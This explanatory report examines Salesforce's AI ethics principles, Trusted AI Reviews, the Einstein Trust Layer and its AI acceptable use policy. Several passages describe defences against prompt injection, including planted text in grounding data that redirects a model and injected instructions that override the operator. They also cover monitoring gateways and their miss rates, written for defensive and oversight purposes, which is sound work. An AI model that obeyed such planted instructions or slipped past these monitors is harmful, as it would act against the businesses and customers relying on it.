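# Salesforce's Trusted AI principles, Einstein Trust Layer and AI acceptable use policy

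## Salesforce's published principles and internal reviews

Salesforce is an American company that sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of customers, sales and support cases. It has sold this software over the internet since 1999, and its revenue reached $41.5 billion in fiscal 2026 (February 2025 to January 2026), according to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. Much of what it now sells uses large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text from a written input called a prompt. Its main LLM product is Agentforce, which businesses use to build AI agents, which are programs that answer customers or employees and take actions in the business's systems, such as updating a record or sending an email.

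Many of the LLMs come from other companies. In August 2026, for instance, Salesforce (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which lets salespeople read and update their Salesforce records from inside Claude. Salesforce therefore often supplies businesses with models it did not build, for uses it does not direct. It has rules both for its own engineers, who could design a bad default, and for customers, who could set up an agent to do something harmful. Its staff work under published principles and an internal review. A set of technical steps called the Einstein Trust Layer (the Trust Layer) stands between a customer's data and the LLM, and customers accept a contract, the Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy (AI AUP), that forbids certain uses. Almost everything the public knows about the principles and the review comes from Salesforce.

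### The principles of 2018

Salesforce dates its five Trusted AI Principles to 2018, the year it began drafting them. It spent about a year collecting comments from engineering, legal, marketing and other departments. Executives then approved the text, including then co-chief executives Marc Benioff and Keith Block. The wording suits the AI of that period, which mostly made predictions and recommendations, such as which sales lead to call first.

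The first principle, "responsible", covers human rights, data protection, scientific standards and enforcement of policies against abuse. Before building an AI feature, staff are expected to ask whether they should build it, as well as whether they can. Salesforce also promises tools that warn a customer when a model relies on a protected category such as race, or on a proxy for one, such as a postcode. Under "accountable", the company promises to seek independent feedback, and cites an advisory council with outside members, customer advisory boards and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

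"Transparent" means that customers should understand why a model made a given recommendation. Salesforce uses model cards for this, which are short documents that describe how it built a model, the model's intended and unintended uses, its known ethical problems and its performance. "Empowering" means that AI should add to human ability. Salesforce supports this principle with tools that need no programming, free courses, and a way to measure disparate impact, a difference in a model's results between groups of people. To make its AI "inclusive", Salesforce tests models on diverse and representative data and holds workshops in which product teams try to foresee their products' consequences.

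### The guidelines of 2023 and their versions for agents

In early 2023, as generative AI reached business software, Salesforce added five guidelines: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) adapts them for AI agents. In that version, accuracy means telling an agent clearly which actions it may take, and giving users citations or other ways to check a doubtful answer. Safety means assessing bias and robustness, protecting personal information, and red teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Honesty includes having consent to use training data and telling people when an AI has written what they are reading. Empowerment means deciding which tasks to automate fully and which need human judgement. Sustainability means using smaller models where possible.

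Salesforce describes the guidelines as an addition to the 2018 principles, so the older list still formally applies, but comparing the two shows how the company's focus changed.

| 2018 principle | Nearest later guideline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Safety | Broad duties on human rights and law narrowed to testing for harmful outputs and protecting personal data |
| Accountable | None | The promise to seek independent feedback has no heading of its own |
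| Transparent | Honesty, partly accuracy | The main duty moved from explaining a prediction to disclosing that an AI wrote a text |
| Empowering | Empowerment | The emphasis moved from tools for non-programmers to hand-offs between agents and people |
| Inclusive | Safety, empowerment | Bias went to the first, accessibility to the second |
| None | Accuracy | New |
| None | Sustainability | New |

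The disappearance of "accountable" matters most for judging whether Salesforce keeps its word, because it was the only heading under which the company promised outside scrutiny. The advisory council behind that promise still exists. Human rights and inclusion also still appear elsewhere. The team that writes the rules for customers uses another list of five principles: human rights, privacy, safety, transparency and inclusion.

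By June 2026 Salesforce had reworded the agent principles again. The safety principle now covers unsafe actions as well as toxic responses, which is a sensible addition for software that acts, but it no longer mentions bias or personal information. The commitment on disclosure has become more qualified. In 2025 the company wrote that it is important to be open when an AI has created content that it delivers on its own. The company now calls for "context-appropriate" disclosure where AI is involved "in meaningful ways", and warns against excessive signals that could reduce clarity. This is reasonable, since people stop reading labels that appear everywhere, but it also makes it harder to argue that a missing label breaches the principle.

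Few clauses in any version are specific enough to check. One covers disclosure by a particular product: anyone who receives an email from a Salesforce sales agent can see whether the agent identifies itself as an AI. Another covers model cards, on which Salesforce's record is mixed. The 2018 principles include an unqualified statement that Salesforce publishes them. In a questionnaire completed for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in April 2025, Salesforce (2025) listed cards for "several" of its predictive models. In fiscal 2026 it expanded the cards to cover its own predictive, generative and agentic models, but not the LLMs it obtains from other firms. The other clauses commit Salesforce only to "strive" or "aspire", and no observation could show that it had failed to do so.

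The principles also have a weaker legal footing than some of Salesforce's other texts. *Trusted AI Resources*, a company list from May 2026, separates "Documentation", a term defined in Salesforce's main contract with customers, from "Informational Resources". Model cards and technical help pages are Documentation. The annual impact reports and the web page containing the principles are Informational Resources, so a customer who wants a promise to rely on would do better to start with the help pages.

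### The office and its councils

The Office of Ethical and Humane Use writes Salesforce's principles and use policies and reviews products against them. Salesforce (2018) announced in December that Paula Goldman would lead the new office as the company's first chief ethical and humane use officer. Pulse's *Salesforce is hiring its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use officer* recounts that technology workers had spent that year protesting against their employers' contracts with the US military and immigration authorities, and that Salesforce was one of those employers.

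Goldman still held the post in September 2026, according to publicity for her book on AI at work, *Manage the Machine*, published that month. A company biography updated in February 2026, *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, also calls her an executive vice president of Product. Her signature in the February 2025 report lacks that second title, though she may already have held it. The Product role places her inside the organisation whose launches her office can delay, which probably helps her to be heard there and makes her less independent of it. The office still appears to have much the same remit, guiding how Salesforce designs, develops and deploys its technology, with accessibility now prominent beside AI ethics.

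Several committees work alongside the office. The Ethical Use Advisory Council, which also dates from 2018, brings together outside experts from universities and civil society, senior executives and frontline employees. It meets quarterly and advises the office on its recommendations to company leaders, who make the decisions. Goldman briefs the board's Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee every quarter. An AI Trust Council of executives from security, engineering, legal, marketing and other departments meets every two weeks. Salesforce says it formed this council to "align and speed up" decisions on AI products, which is a reasonable business aim but different from restraint. Apart from the board, the Ethical Use Advisory Council is the only one of these bodies with outside experts among its members, and its role is advisory.

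The clearest example in Salesforce's account of the company refusing to build a technology is from 2017, before these principles and reviews existed. Salesforce weighed the accuracy, bias and privacy problems of facial recognition and chose not to develop it.

### How a Trusted AI Review works

The office's main tool is the Trusted AI Review. A product team starts one by submitting a request and answering questions meant to identify likely risks. A scoring framework turns the answers into a priority, and products with high scores get a closer review. For these, a product manager from the office calls a kickoff meeting, opens a shared chat channel with the team, and goes over what the product does, which technology it uses and who will use it.

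The manager then lists the ways the product could do harm and assesses each one without safeguards (the inherent risk) and with them (the residual risk). The residual risk matters more for a launch because it is the risk the company accepts by going ahead. If a safeguard needs more evidence, the office's testing team tests it, using both set thresholds and judgement.

Findings from the review go into the same system that Salesforce's engineers use for ordinary software faults. Each ethical risk becomes a "bug" with an owner, a severity score and a deadline based on that score, and an unresolved bug can block or delay a launch. This is the most concrete part of the process because a bug requires a product team to act in a way that a principle does not. However, none of the cases in the 2025 report involves a launch stopped by such a bug.

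By fiscal 2026 Salesforce had added automated triage at the start of its reviews and an attestation at the end, in which the product team declares before deployment that it has followed the company's standards. Teams "may" retest a system after an update, which is a loose rule for products whose behaviour depends partly on other firms' models.

The fullest published example is the 2025 review of the Agentforce Sales Development Representative. This agent emails potential customers, answers common questions, schedules calls and passes harder questions to a human salesperson. Salesforce lists five risks:

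- **Abusive replies.** A recipient might swear at the agent and draw an unprofessional answer. The agent removes such people from the mailing list and does not retaliate.
- **Bias.** Somebody might ask about a culturally sensitive matter, such as religious dress. The agent answers from the customer's own documents, or passes the question to a person if it is not confident.
- **Leaks.** The agent might reveal data about other potential customers. It works within the access permissions that already apply, and the security team checked that it did not expose data without authorisation.
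- **Prompt injection.** An attacker might write text that causes the LLM to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Salesforce tested whether the agent deflected such messages.
- **Lack of oversight.** The agent might send emails that no sales manager has seen. By default it sends them in batches after a delay, so that a manager can read them first.

On the last point, the company admitted that its remedy was incomplete. The emails are stored in each lead's separate record, so a manager has no good view of what the agent is sending overall. People can check individual exchanges, but the agent could make the same small mistake in thousands of them without anyone noticing the pattern. Salesforce wrote that it was developing dashboards. Oddly, it also lists storing every email in the lead's record as a transparency and accountability measure, even though this makes the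 agent's overall activity hard to see.

The review of the sales agent includes no risk ratings, severity score for the oversight problem or date for the repair. In fiscal 2026 the company introduced Agentforce Observability, which includes monitoring of hand-offs to humans. That description does not make clear whether it gives sales managers the overall view they lacked.

The 2026 cases in Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice* are better evidence that reviews change products. One case concerns an agent that takes complaints for public bodies. Reviewers worried that agencies would deploy the default settings without adapting them, so Salesforce removed the ready-made configurations and limited which sensitive complaints the agent handles. Another agent estimates which credits a student can transfer between universities. It wrongly reported "no match" when course names differed slightly,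 so the team replaced approximate text matching with structured data and labelled the results as estimates. Both reviews changed the design, and the first change makes the product less convenient to sell. But Salesforce claims "more accurate credit evaluations" without giving an error rate from before or after the change.

### The company's figures

Salesforce reported in its OECD filing that it had carried out 19 internal and 2 external red-teaming exercises on its generative AI models and applications by September 2024. It did not say how many models and applications it had, so the share tested is unknown. The products it names as externally tested, two versions of the coding assistant Einstein for Developers and a research model called PixelPlayground, are not Agentforce agents.

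The filing also contains two test results. Testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in one marketing feature, but the filing doesn't give the starting rate. If the reduction is relative, the rate could have fallen from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%, and about two-thirds of the bad outputs remained either way. In the second, more informative result, Salesforce worked with a systems integrator, a firm that installs its products for customers, and cut biased outputs from 69% to 4%. This is a large improvement, but a starting rate of 69% suggests that the testers chose prompts likely to draw out bias, in which case neither number estimates what ordinary users would see. Salesforce doesn't say how many prompts it used or how it defined a biased output. If the engineers adjusted the system using the same prompts they later used to score it, the 4% makes the system look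 better than it is.

Salesforce also cautions in the filing that a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how harmful a text is, does not show how often a model produces toxic text or how severe that text is. It adds that models may do well on public tests because they have trained on those tests.

Salesforce's accounts of its own reviews can show that a review exists, what its steps are and what kinds of fault it finds. They are most trustworthy when the company reports something to its own disadvantage, as it did with the sales agent's oversight. They are poor evidence of how often the review fails, because Salesforce chooses the cases and knows about the ones it leaves out. Most of the tests also take place before launch, and customers then configure the agents with their own data and instructions.

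In May 2026, Salesforce reported in *Trust in the Era of Agents* that it had reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment during fiscal 2026. The publication does not include how many escaped review, or how many the office changed, delayed or refused. Since only higher-risk cases go on to a product manager, some of the 610 or so reviews may have involved little more than a questionnaire and standard guidance. Salesforce paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to provide limited assurance, a lighter check than a full audit, on parts of its stakeholder report for that year, but this covered selected environmental and employee data and not the AI review counts.

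## How the Einstein Trust Layer handles a prompt and a response

Outsiders can check more of Salesforce's technical documentation than of its principles, because the documentation describes specific steps that the software performs. The main example is the Trust Layer, which serves the company's safety guideline by protecting personal data in prompts sent to an LLM and checking the responses for harmful language.

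In October 2023 Salesforce published a walkthrough for developers that follows one prompt through the layer. In the example, an employee wants a short overview of a customer, William Clark. The prompt is a template with blanks for Clark's name, a description of him, how much he has spent, the year he became a customer, the tasks staff have recorded about him and his recent orders. An LLM needs such details to write a useful overview, but the business may not want to share them all with another company.

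The steps run in much the same order in 2026. Salesforce has changed the models that receive the prompt and the classifier that scores the answer, and it no longer masks personal data in prompts from AI agents.

### Filling the template

The layer first fills the blanks that refer directly to Clark's record, a step called secure data retrieval. The values come from the record page if the employee has it open, or from a database query if an automated process runs the prompt. According to Salesforce's 2025 report, the usual access permissions apply, so the prompt should contain only what the user may see. This protection depends on the customer's own settings, since an employee with access to too many records can also put too many into a prompt.

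The remaining blanks are filled with data from elsewhere. The tasks come through Flow, Salesforce's tool for automating processes, and the orders come from outside systems through Data Cloud, a data store that Salesforce has since renamed Data 360. Grounding means adding a customer's records to a prompt so that the answer is based on them, and this second stage is called dynamic grounding. In 2023 Salesforce was working on a search that would find relevant passages in a customer's documents. By early 2025 its products used this kind of search to retrieve knowledge articles and cited them in answers.

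Grounding gives the model facts, but it also brings in text that other people wrote. An attacker who plants a malicious passage in that text can change the model's answer, so Salesforce advises customers to ground models only in content they own, control and verify.

### Masking names and numbers

Data masking replaces personal or payment data with placeholders before an LLM receives the prompt. For example, a detection tool finds "William Clark" and replaces it with PERSON_0. A second name would become PERSON_1. The layer temporarily stores each name with its placeholder so it can restore the real names later.

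The 2023 tool had to recognise sensitive data from the text itself. Salesforce added field-based masking, which relies on the sensitivity labels that customers give their data fields, in the release covered by *See What's New with Einstein, Slack, and Platform Spring '25*. If a customer has labelled the field that contains Clark's name, the software no longer has to recognise the words as a name.

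Detection can miss sensitive data. Salesforce warns developers that no model can guarantee 100% accuracy, particularly when a business handles data from several countries. It reports good results in internal testing but doesn't say how often detection misses data. The tool can also mask too much. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of a user who asks for help downloading the Amazon app. The tool hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user means. In a second example, the tool masks a ten-digit order number because it looks like a US phone number, and the model has to summarise the order without it.

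Masking also limits the length of a prompt. With masking on, every model can handle at most 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text) across the prompt and response combined. This is around 50,000 English words, which is more than enough for Clark's overview but well below the capacity of many current models. Salesforce's *Supported Models* list from September 2026 directs customers who want the full capacity to the setting that turns masking off.

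Customers may not put certain kinds of data into a prompt, even if the data would be masked. Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Security, Privacy and Architecture* (2026) forbids them to submit credit or debit card numbers to any of these services, or bank account and government identity numbers to nearly all of them. Masking is therefore a safeguard against mistakes, and a business that sent card numbers because it relied on the layer to mask them would be breaking the terms.

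After masking, the layer adds instructions before and after the prompt. They are meant to resist prompt injection and to discourage the model from inventing an answer when the context doesn't contain one. These instructions are only text, and a model usually but not always follows them. By 2025 Salesforce was also describing filters based on lists of forbidden content and machine-learning tools that look for malicious insertions.

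### Agents work without masking

If the request about William Clark comes from an Agentforce agent, the model receives his real name, because Salesforce switched masking off for agents in 2024. Salesforce's 2025 report lists masking among the safeguards that make agents safer, but notes in a footnote that it doesn't apply to them. In May 2026, Salesforce's training unit *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* still described masking as "currently disabled for agents". Masking remains available in features such as Service Replies, which drafts answers for support staff, and in prompt templates that customers run in Prompt Builder or through Flow.

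Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* gives three reasons: masking slowed agents down, it interfered with how they plan and carry out actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent needs an account's details to find similar accounts.

This explanation is believable, and the Amazon example shows the same problem in a simpler setting. But an agent can look up records on its own and reply without a person reading the draft, so the exemption covers the product where customers are least able to notice what is in a prompt. Access controls, the rules a customer writes for its agents and the provider's promise not to keep the data still apply.

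Some descriptions of the product don't reflect the change. Salesforce's article about agents, *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, lists configurable masking among the Trust Layer's safeguards. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, describes masking as a normal step when an agent processes a request. The footnote and the training unit are better evidence because they deal with the exclusion directly and Salesforce has little reason to understate its own protection.

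### Which model receives the prompt

A gateway sends the finished prompt, encrypted, to the chosen model. In 2023 OpenAI was the only outside provider. By September 2026 Salesforce also listed models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and, in beta, NVIDIA. The newest models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

Where a model runs matters as much for a customer's data as who made it. The Anthropic and Amazon models run on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, inside what Salesforce calls its Trust Boundary, so a prompt to Claude stays within a network that Salesforce controls. Salesforce's partners operate the OpenAI and Google models.

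Salesforce announced the Claude arrangement in the same article that explained the end of masking for agents. The arrangement partly makes up for the loss of masking, but it is not the default. In September 2026, Agentforce's standard setting was a mix of models that included OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs outside the boundary. A customer that wants to keep its agents' unmasked prompts inside the boundary has to select the Amazon-hosted option.

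The model behind a product can also change without the customer choosing a new one. According to Salesforce's *Infrastructure and Sub-processors* (2026), if OpenAI's service fails, data from several products goes temporarily to Microsoft's Azure servers, in the customer's own region if there is room. When a provider retires a model, Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement. *Supported Models* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the Amazon-hosted agent option, but also lists it among the models whose requests now go to Sonnet 4.6.

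### What zero data retention means

Zero data retention is a contractual commitment by an outside model provider not to keep prompts or responses after processing them. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* states that the company has such agreements with its LLM providers. These agreements address the risk that a provider's servers or logs keep a copy. Salesforce's training unit *Follow the Response Journey* says that the model "forgets" the prompt, but an LLM doesn't normally learn from a prompt by answering it.

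The commitment covers only storage, so the provider's systems still process any data the layer hasn't masked. It also doesn't cover copies that Salesforce or its customers hold. After a contract ends, Salesforce may keep customer data in inactive form for up to 120 days and then take up to another 120 to delete it.

OpenAI usually keeps prompts and responses for a time to look for abuse of its models. In the 2023 arrangement, its moderation service could examine a prompt as it arrived, alert Salesforce to a problem and then discard the text. Salesforce now describes an agreement under which Salesforce does the moderation itself. Both methods can catch a single bad message, but they don't let the provider look back over weeks of harmless-looking requests to find an attack spread across them.

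That weakness led to an exception in 2026. When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, in June, it required 30-day retention of every prompt and output. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement system will store the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

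OpenAI takes a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, which Willing (2026) describes in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. The system looks for risks across many interactions while the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of activity. That signal is still a kind of record, and Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" extends to logs, metadata and safety signals. Businesses that use the Trust Layer reach OpenAI through Salesforce, so they also have to ask which of the two companies would hold the monitoring data.

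Salesforce's model list for September 2026 contains no Fable or Mythos model, so Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't seem to have affected the models that Salesforce supplies. Customers can also connect a model through their own account with a provider. The prompt still goes through the Trust Layer, with masking and scoring available, but Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* treats the provider as outside Salesforce's supply chain and leaves the customer to rely on its own contract with that provider. A business that had connected Fable 5 in this way during the summer would have come under the 30-day rule. Customers have a financial reason to connect their own model, because it uses 30% fewer of the units in which Salesforce bills for AI.

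### How the layer scores harmful language

When the overview comes back, still referring to PERSON_0, the layer estimates whether it is harmful. The 2023 detector combined a rule-based profanity filter with a classifier built on Flan-T5-base, a small language model from Google. Salesforce trained the classifier on 2.3 million prompts from seven datasets that had legal approval. Scoring worked only in English.

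The detector covered seven categories: toxicity, hate, attacks on someone's identity, violence, physical harm, sexual content and profanity. "Toxicity" meant rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, and physical harm included unsafe advice and encouragement of self-harm. An overall safety score combined the results on a scale from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

In a later article on toxicity detection, Salesforce describes a newer version that uses DistilBERT, a compact model suited to classifying text, alongside the profanity filter. It scans both prompts and responses, and supports English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Japanese. It drops the general "toxicity" category, leaving six. *SFR-Guard* describes classifiers that Salesforce's researchers have since built, which explain their judgements in words, but it isn't clear whether the Trust Layer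 uses them.

Other accounts list different categories. *Follow the Response Journey* has five, without identity, while the 2025 report includes drug use and self-harm. The scales also differ, which is a more practical problem. In the training unit, the overall score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most toxic, the reverse of the 2023 safety score. Individual category scores also rise with toxicity. An administrator who sets up an alert with the scale reversed would flag the least toxic messages and miss the most toxic ones.

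### Who decides what happens to a flagged response

In 2023 Salesforce wrote that the layer could "filter" a response, but it described a mechanism for scoring responses. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, which was current in October 2026, the layer returns a yes-or-no flag and the category scores to the application that requested the text, and stores them for review. Developers and customers choose what to do next, such as hiding the response, sending it to a person or letting it through. Customers can also adjust the detection thresholds, according to the 2025 report.

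A positive flag indicates high confidence that the text is toxic, but a negative flag means only that the classifier detected no toxicity. Salesforce warns that regional expressions are especially hard to judge. With Service Replies, a support worker reads the draft and can discard it. If an AI agent replies on its own, a stored score may not help until after the customer has read the message, unless the business has set a rule in advance.

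*Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) presents A2X Guard, a newer system from Salesforce's research group. It is a gateway for conversations between a company's systems and outside AI agents. It checks each message, along with the conversation so far, for 17 kinds of risk. Depending on thresholds the company sets, it automatically lets the message through, holds it for a person or blocks it.

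In a test on 391 conversations containing 1,608 policy violations, A2X Guard caught 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless messages. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, caught 79% but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless messages, which would overwhelm human reviewers. A2X Guard is clearly more usable, but it still missed around 400 violations. These are the developers' own results, and the task differs from scoring toxic language, but they show that blocking flagged messages would also stop some harmless ones. That may be why a general-purpose layer might let customers decide whether to block.

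### The answer and its record

After scoring the response, the layer replaces the placeholders with the original values, so the employee sees the name William Clark in the overview instead of PERSON_0. The employee can accept, edit or reject the response. In some products, they can also give it a thumbs up or down, with a reason.

The audit trail logs each exchange's original prompt, the model's unedited output, the toxicity scores and what the user did with the result, all with timestamps. In its 2025 report, Salesforce also promises a record of which actions an agent took, why, and what data influenced it. The log is kept in Data 360, the customer's data store within Salesforce. Salesforce's *Configure LLM Data Masking Policies* notes that the Trust Layer cannot work correctly without Data 360.

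The customer therefore keeps a detailed copy of the text that the provider has promised to discard under zero data retention. This copy is useful for investigating complaints, but it is also a new collection of sensitive information that the customer has to secure and, where privacy law requires, delete.

### What a customer can check

Masking is the easiest promise to test. A customer can put an invented name and address into a prompt template, run it, and check the audit trail to see whether the layer replaced them. By repeating this with the kinds of names and records it handles, the customer could measure how often masking misses data, a rate Salesforce doesn't publish. The audit trail also shows which records grounding added and what toxicity scores the response received. The setup pages show whether masking is on and which model option the agents use.

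No such test can confirm zero data retention, because the audit trail records only what happened on Salesforce's side of the gateway and would look the same if a provider had kept a copy. Salesforce says it has written agreements with the companies that process data for it and that their compliance is subject to regular audits. A customer has to either rely on those agreements and audits or choose a model inside the Trust Boundary, which reduces the number of companies it has to trust.

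Salesforce doesn't promise that the final text will be right. *Trust Layer* tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for any generated response they share, and recommends that a person check each one in most uses. The employee who asked about William Clark can check the overview before using it. A business that lets an agent answer the public directly gives up that check but is still responsible for what the agent sends.

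## What the AI acceptable use policy forbids and how it is applied

Businesses that use Salesforce's AI accept the limits on its use set out in the AI AUP, which Salesforce (2023) announced on 23 August 2023. CIO Dive described the policy as the company's latest effort to reassure would-be buyers of AI, after the launch of the Trust Layer that June.

Salesforce said it wrote the policy to keep its products from causing avoidable harm and to meet the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Model developers restrict how people may use their models, so a company that passes those models on to customers needs the customers to accept similar rules. Before releasing the policy, Salesforce consulted partners, industry leaders, developers and a subcommittee of its Ethical Use Advisory Council. According to *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy* (Crouse, 2023), Paula Goldman,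 whose office drafts the company's use policies, supervised the writing.

The latest known version of the policy, dated 5 August 2025, covers customers' use of any Salesforce service that contains AI (Salesforce, 2025). It also covers other companies' AI products when they work with a Salesforce service, so a business that connects its own model must still follow the rules. Customers must also prevent their users and any third party from breaking the rules. A violation is a material breach of the customer's main contract, which in ordinary contract law means a breach serious enough for the other side to end it. The policy places no duties on Salesforce, and Salesforce can change the policy with immediate effect by posting a new version online.

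### What customers may not do

Seven bans apply to all AI services, including older ones that only make predictions. Three more apply only to generative AI.

The policy's most detailed conditions cover automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", such as refusing someone a loan. Customers may use AI in these decisions only if a person makes the final decision and the people affected can get an explanation.

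Customers may not use AI to generate individualised advice that a licensed professional would normally give, such as legal or financial advice. They also may not use it to give a consumer individual medical advice, treatment or a diagnosis. Companies in regulated industries may still use AI for ordinary customer support. For example, a bank's AI agent could explain how to open a pension account, but not tell a particular saver how much to put into it. Professionals may also use AI for related work, such as summarising a file, if a qualified person reviews the output.

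Customers also may not explicitly predict a person's protected characteristics, such as race, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, or categorise people by them. Salesforce exempts tools designed to find fraud or security breaches, and tools that reduce bias in its own AI. Under the same heading, customers may not submit images, video or audio to create or analyse biometric identifiers such as face prints and voiceprints.

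The ban on social scoring applies when a customer rates people on their social behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. Customers also may not use profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

The policy bars employers and schools from using AI to detect people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bars all customers from creating or expanding a facial recognition database. Salesforce decided in 2017 not to develop facial recognition itself, and the policy extends that decision to its customers. The restriction still applies when a customer connects another company's product.

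The policy is inconsistent on this point, however. It forbids real-time biometric recognition in public spaces for law enforcement, unless the law expressly permits an exception, such as a search for a missing person. But it also bans submitting images to analyse face prints, with no such exception. If that ban always holds, police could never use the law enforcement exception. Salesforce doesn't explain how the two clauses apply together.

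The remaining bans that apply to all AI services cover deception and child abuse. Deception includes plagiarism, manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The child abuse clause has no exceptions and covers any material that may harm minors, including artificial images of sexual abuse.

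Customers also may not use generative AI to develop, advertise or sell weapons on the United States Munitions List, the government's list of controlled military items. They may not use it to produce sexually explicit material or run sexual chatbots. The ban on political campaigning covers public material that may influence legislation, regulation or a court ruling, as well as an election. A charity that used Agentforce to draft a public appeal for a change in the law would appear to break this ban.

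Customers must also disclose some uses of AI. They must tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, including one that speaks on the telephone, unless there is a "human in the loop". Salesforce doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a worker who glances at each message is enough. Where the law requires it, customers must also offer a way to reach a person. They may not pass off AI-generated content as human work, and they must tell people when they use a permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system on them.

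### A lender that ranks applicants

If a lender uses AI in Salesforce to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, a loan officer must make the final decision on each application. The officer must also consider something besides the ranking, such as the applicant's reason for a missed payment. The lender must be open about the AI's role and the logic of the process. It must also give applicants a right to an explanation of that role and of the main reasons for the decision.

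If the officer reads only the top 50 files and the software refuses everyone else, the lender has broken the policy, because no human decided the other 150 cases. It is harder to tell whether the lender has broken it if the officer opens all 200 files but follows the ranking every time. The lender could say that a human made each decision, and the policy has no test for how independent that human must be. Constant agreement with the ranking wouldn't prove that the officer left the decisions to the software, since the ranking might be good.

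The rule is stricter for payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans, usually at high interest. They may not use AI in an automated decision process even when a human makes the final decision.

Ordinary lenders have a different problem, because Salesforce lists "financial status" as a protected characteristic. Estimating whether someone will repay is close to predicting their financial status, and ranking people by income and debts categorises them by it. Read literally, the policy forbids ranking that its clause on automated decisions allows. Salesforce probably doesn't intend this, since a separate ban on payday lending would be pointless if the policy already ruled out all credit ranking. But the only stated exceptions are for security, fraud and bias, so a cautious lender would ask Salesforce to confirm in writing that credit ranking is allowed.

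A shop that divides its mailing list by age, or a clinic that sorts patients by medical condition, has the same problem as lenders because it also categorises people by a listed characteristic. These are common uses of CRM software.

### How the text has changed

The policy's first version, from 2023, already required a human to make the final decision and to consider information beyond the AI's recommendation, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers*. It also banned deepfakes, weapons development, political campaigns and adult content.

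The next full text available for comparison comes from Alibaba Cloud (2024), which adapted the policy in June 2024 for the Salesforce products it offers in China. Some clauses are plainly local, including one on core socialist values that also prohibits obscene and pornographic content. The adaptation lacks Salesforce's ban on political campaigns and its separate clause on adult content. Both appear in the versions before and after, so their absence probably reflects the Chinese setting. Much of the remaining wording closely matches Salesforce's later text. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, contains a short summary of the policy from April 2025, which falls between the adaptation and that later text.

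| Subject | June 2024, China version | April 2025, summary | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Not mentioned | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Banned | Banned | Banned in the general use policy |
| Deepfakes meant to sway audiences | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned in the general use policy |
| Uses that risk death or serious injury | "Not intended" | "Not intended" | Banned in the general use policy |
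| Protected characteristics | No predicting | No predicting | No predicting or categorising |
| Explanation of an automated decision | Not required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | Not mentioned | Required even if obvious |
| Social scoring, crime prediction from profiling, emotion detection | Not mentioned as such | Not mentioned | Banned, with exceptions |

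Salesforce dropped its ban on dating apps. The ban appears in neither the August text nor the general use policy dated 8 July 2025, which covers all Salesforce services (Salesforce, 2025). A dating company may now use the AI as long as it avoids sexual content and erotic chat.

The clauses on deepfakes and coordinated inauthentic behaviour (using groups of accounts to manipulate public debate) now appear in the general policy in almost the same words. Salesforce probably moved them there, although the general policy may already have included them. They now apply whether or not a customer uses AI.

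Salesforce replaced its notice about death and serious injury with a ban. The notice had told customers that Salesforce did not intend its generative AI for uses that risked either, "including through warfare or the operation of critical infrastructure". The general policy instead forbids activity in which the use or failure of a service may kill or seriously injure someone, or cause significant damage to property, but it doesn't mention warfare or infrastructure. Salesforce had also encouraged customers to consider whether their use of AI was safe, and the August text makes them responsible for determining whether it is.

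The new disclosure rule for customers is stricter than the one Salesforce now sets for itself. It drops the exception for cases where AI use is obvious from context, whereas by June 2026 the company's own principle called only for "context-appropriate" disclosure.

Most of the new bans closely follow Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers social scoring, crime prediction based solely on profiling, emotion recognition at work and in education, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. It also covers manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The new duty to explain decisions resembles the Act's right to an explanation, which people have when a high-risk system contributes to a decision about them.

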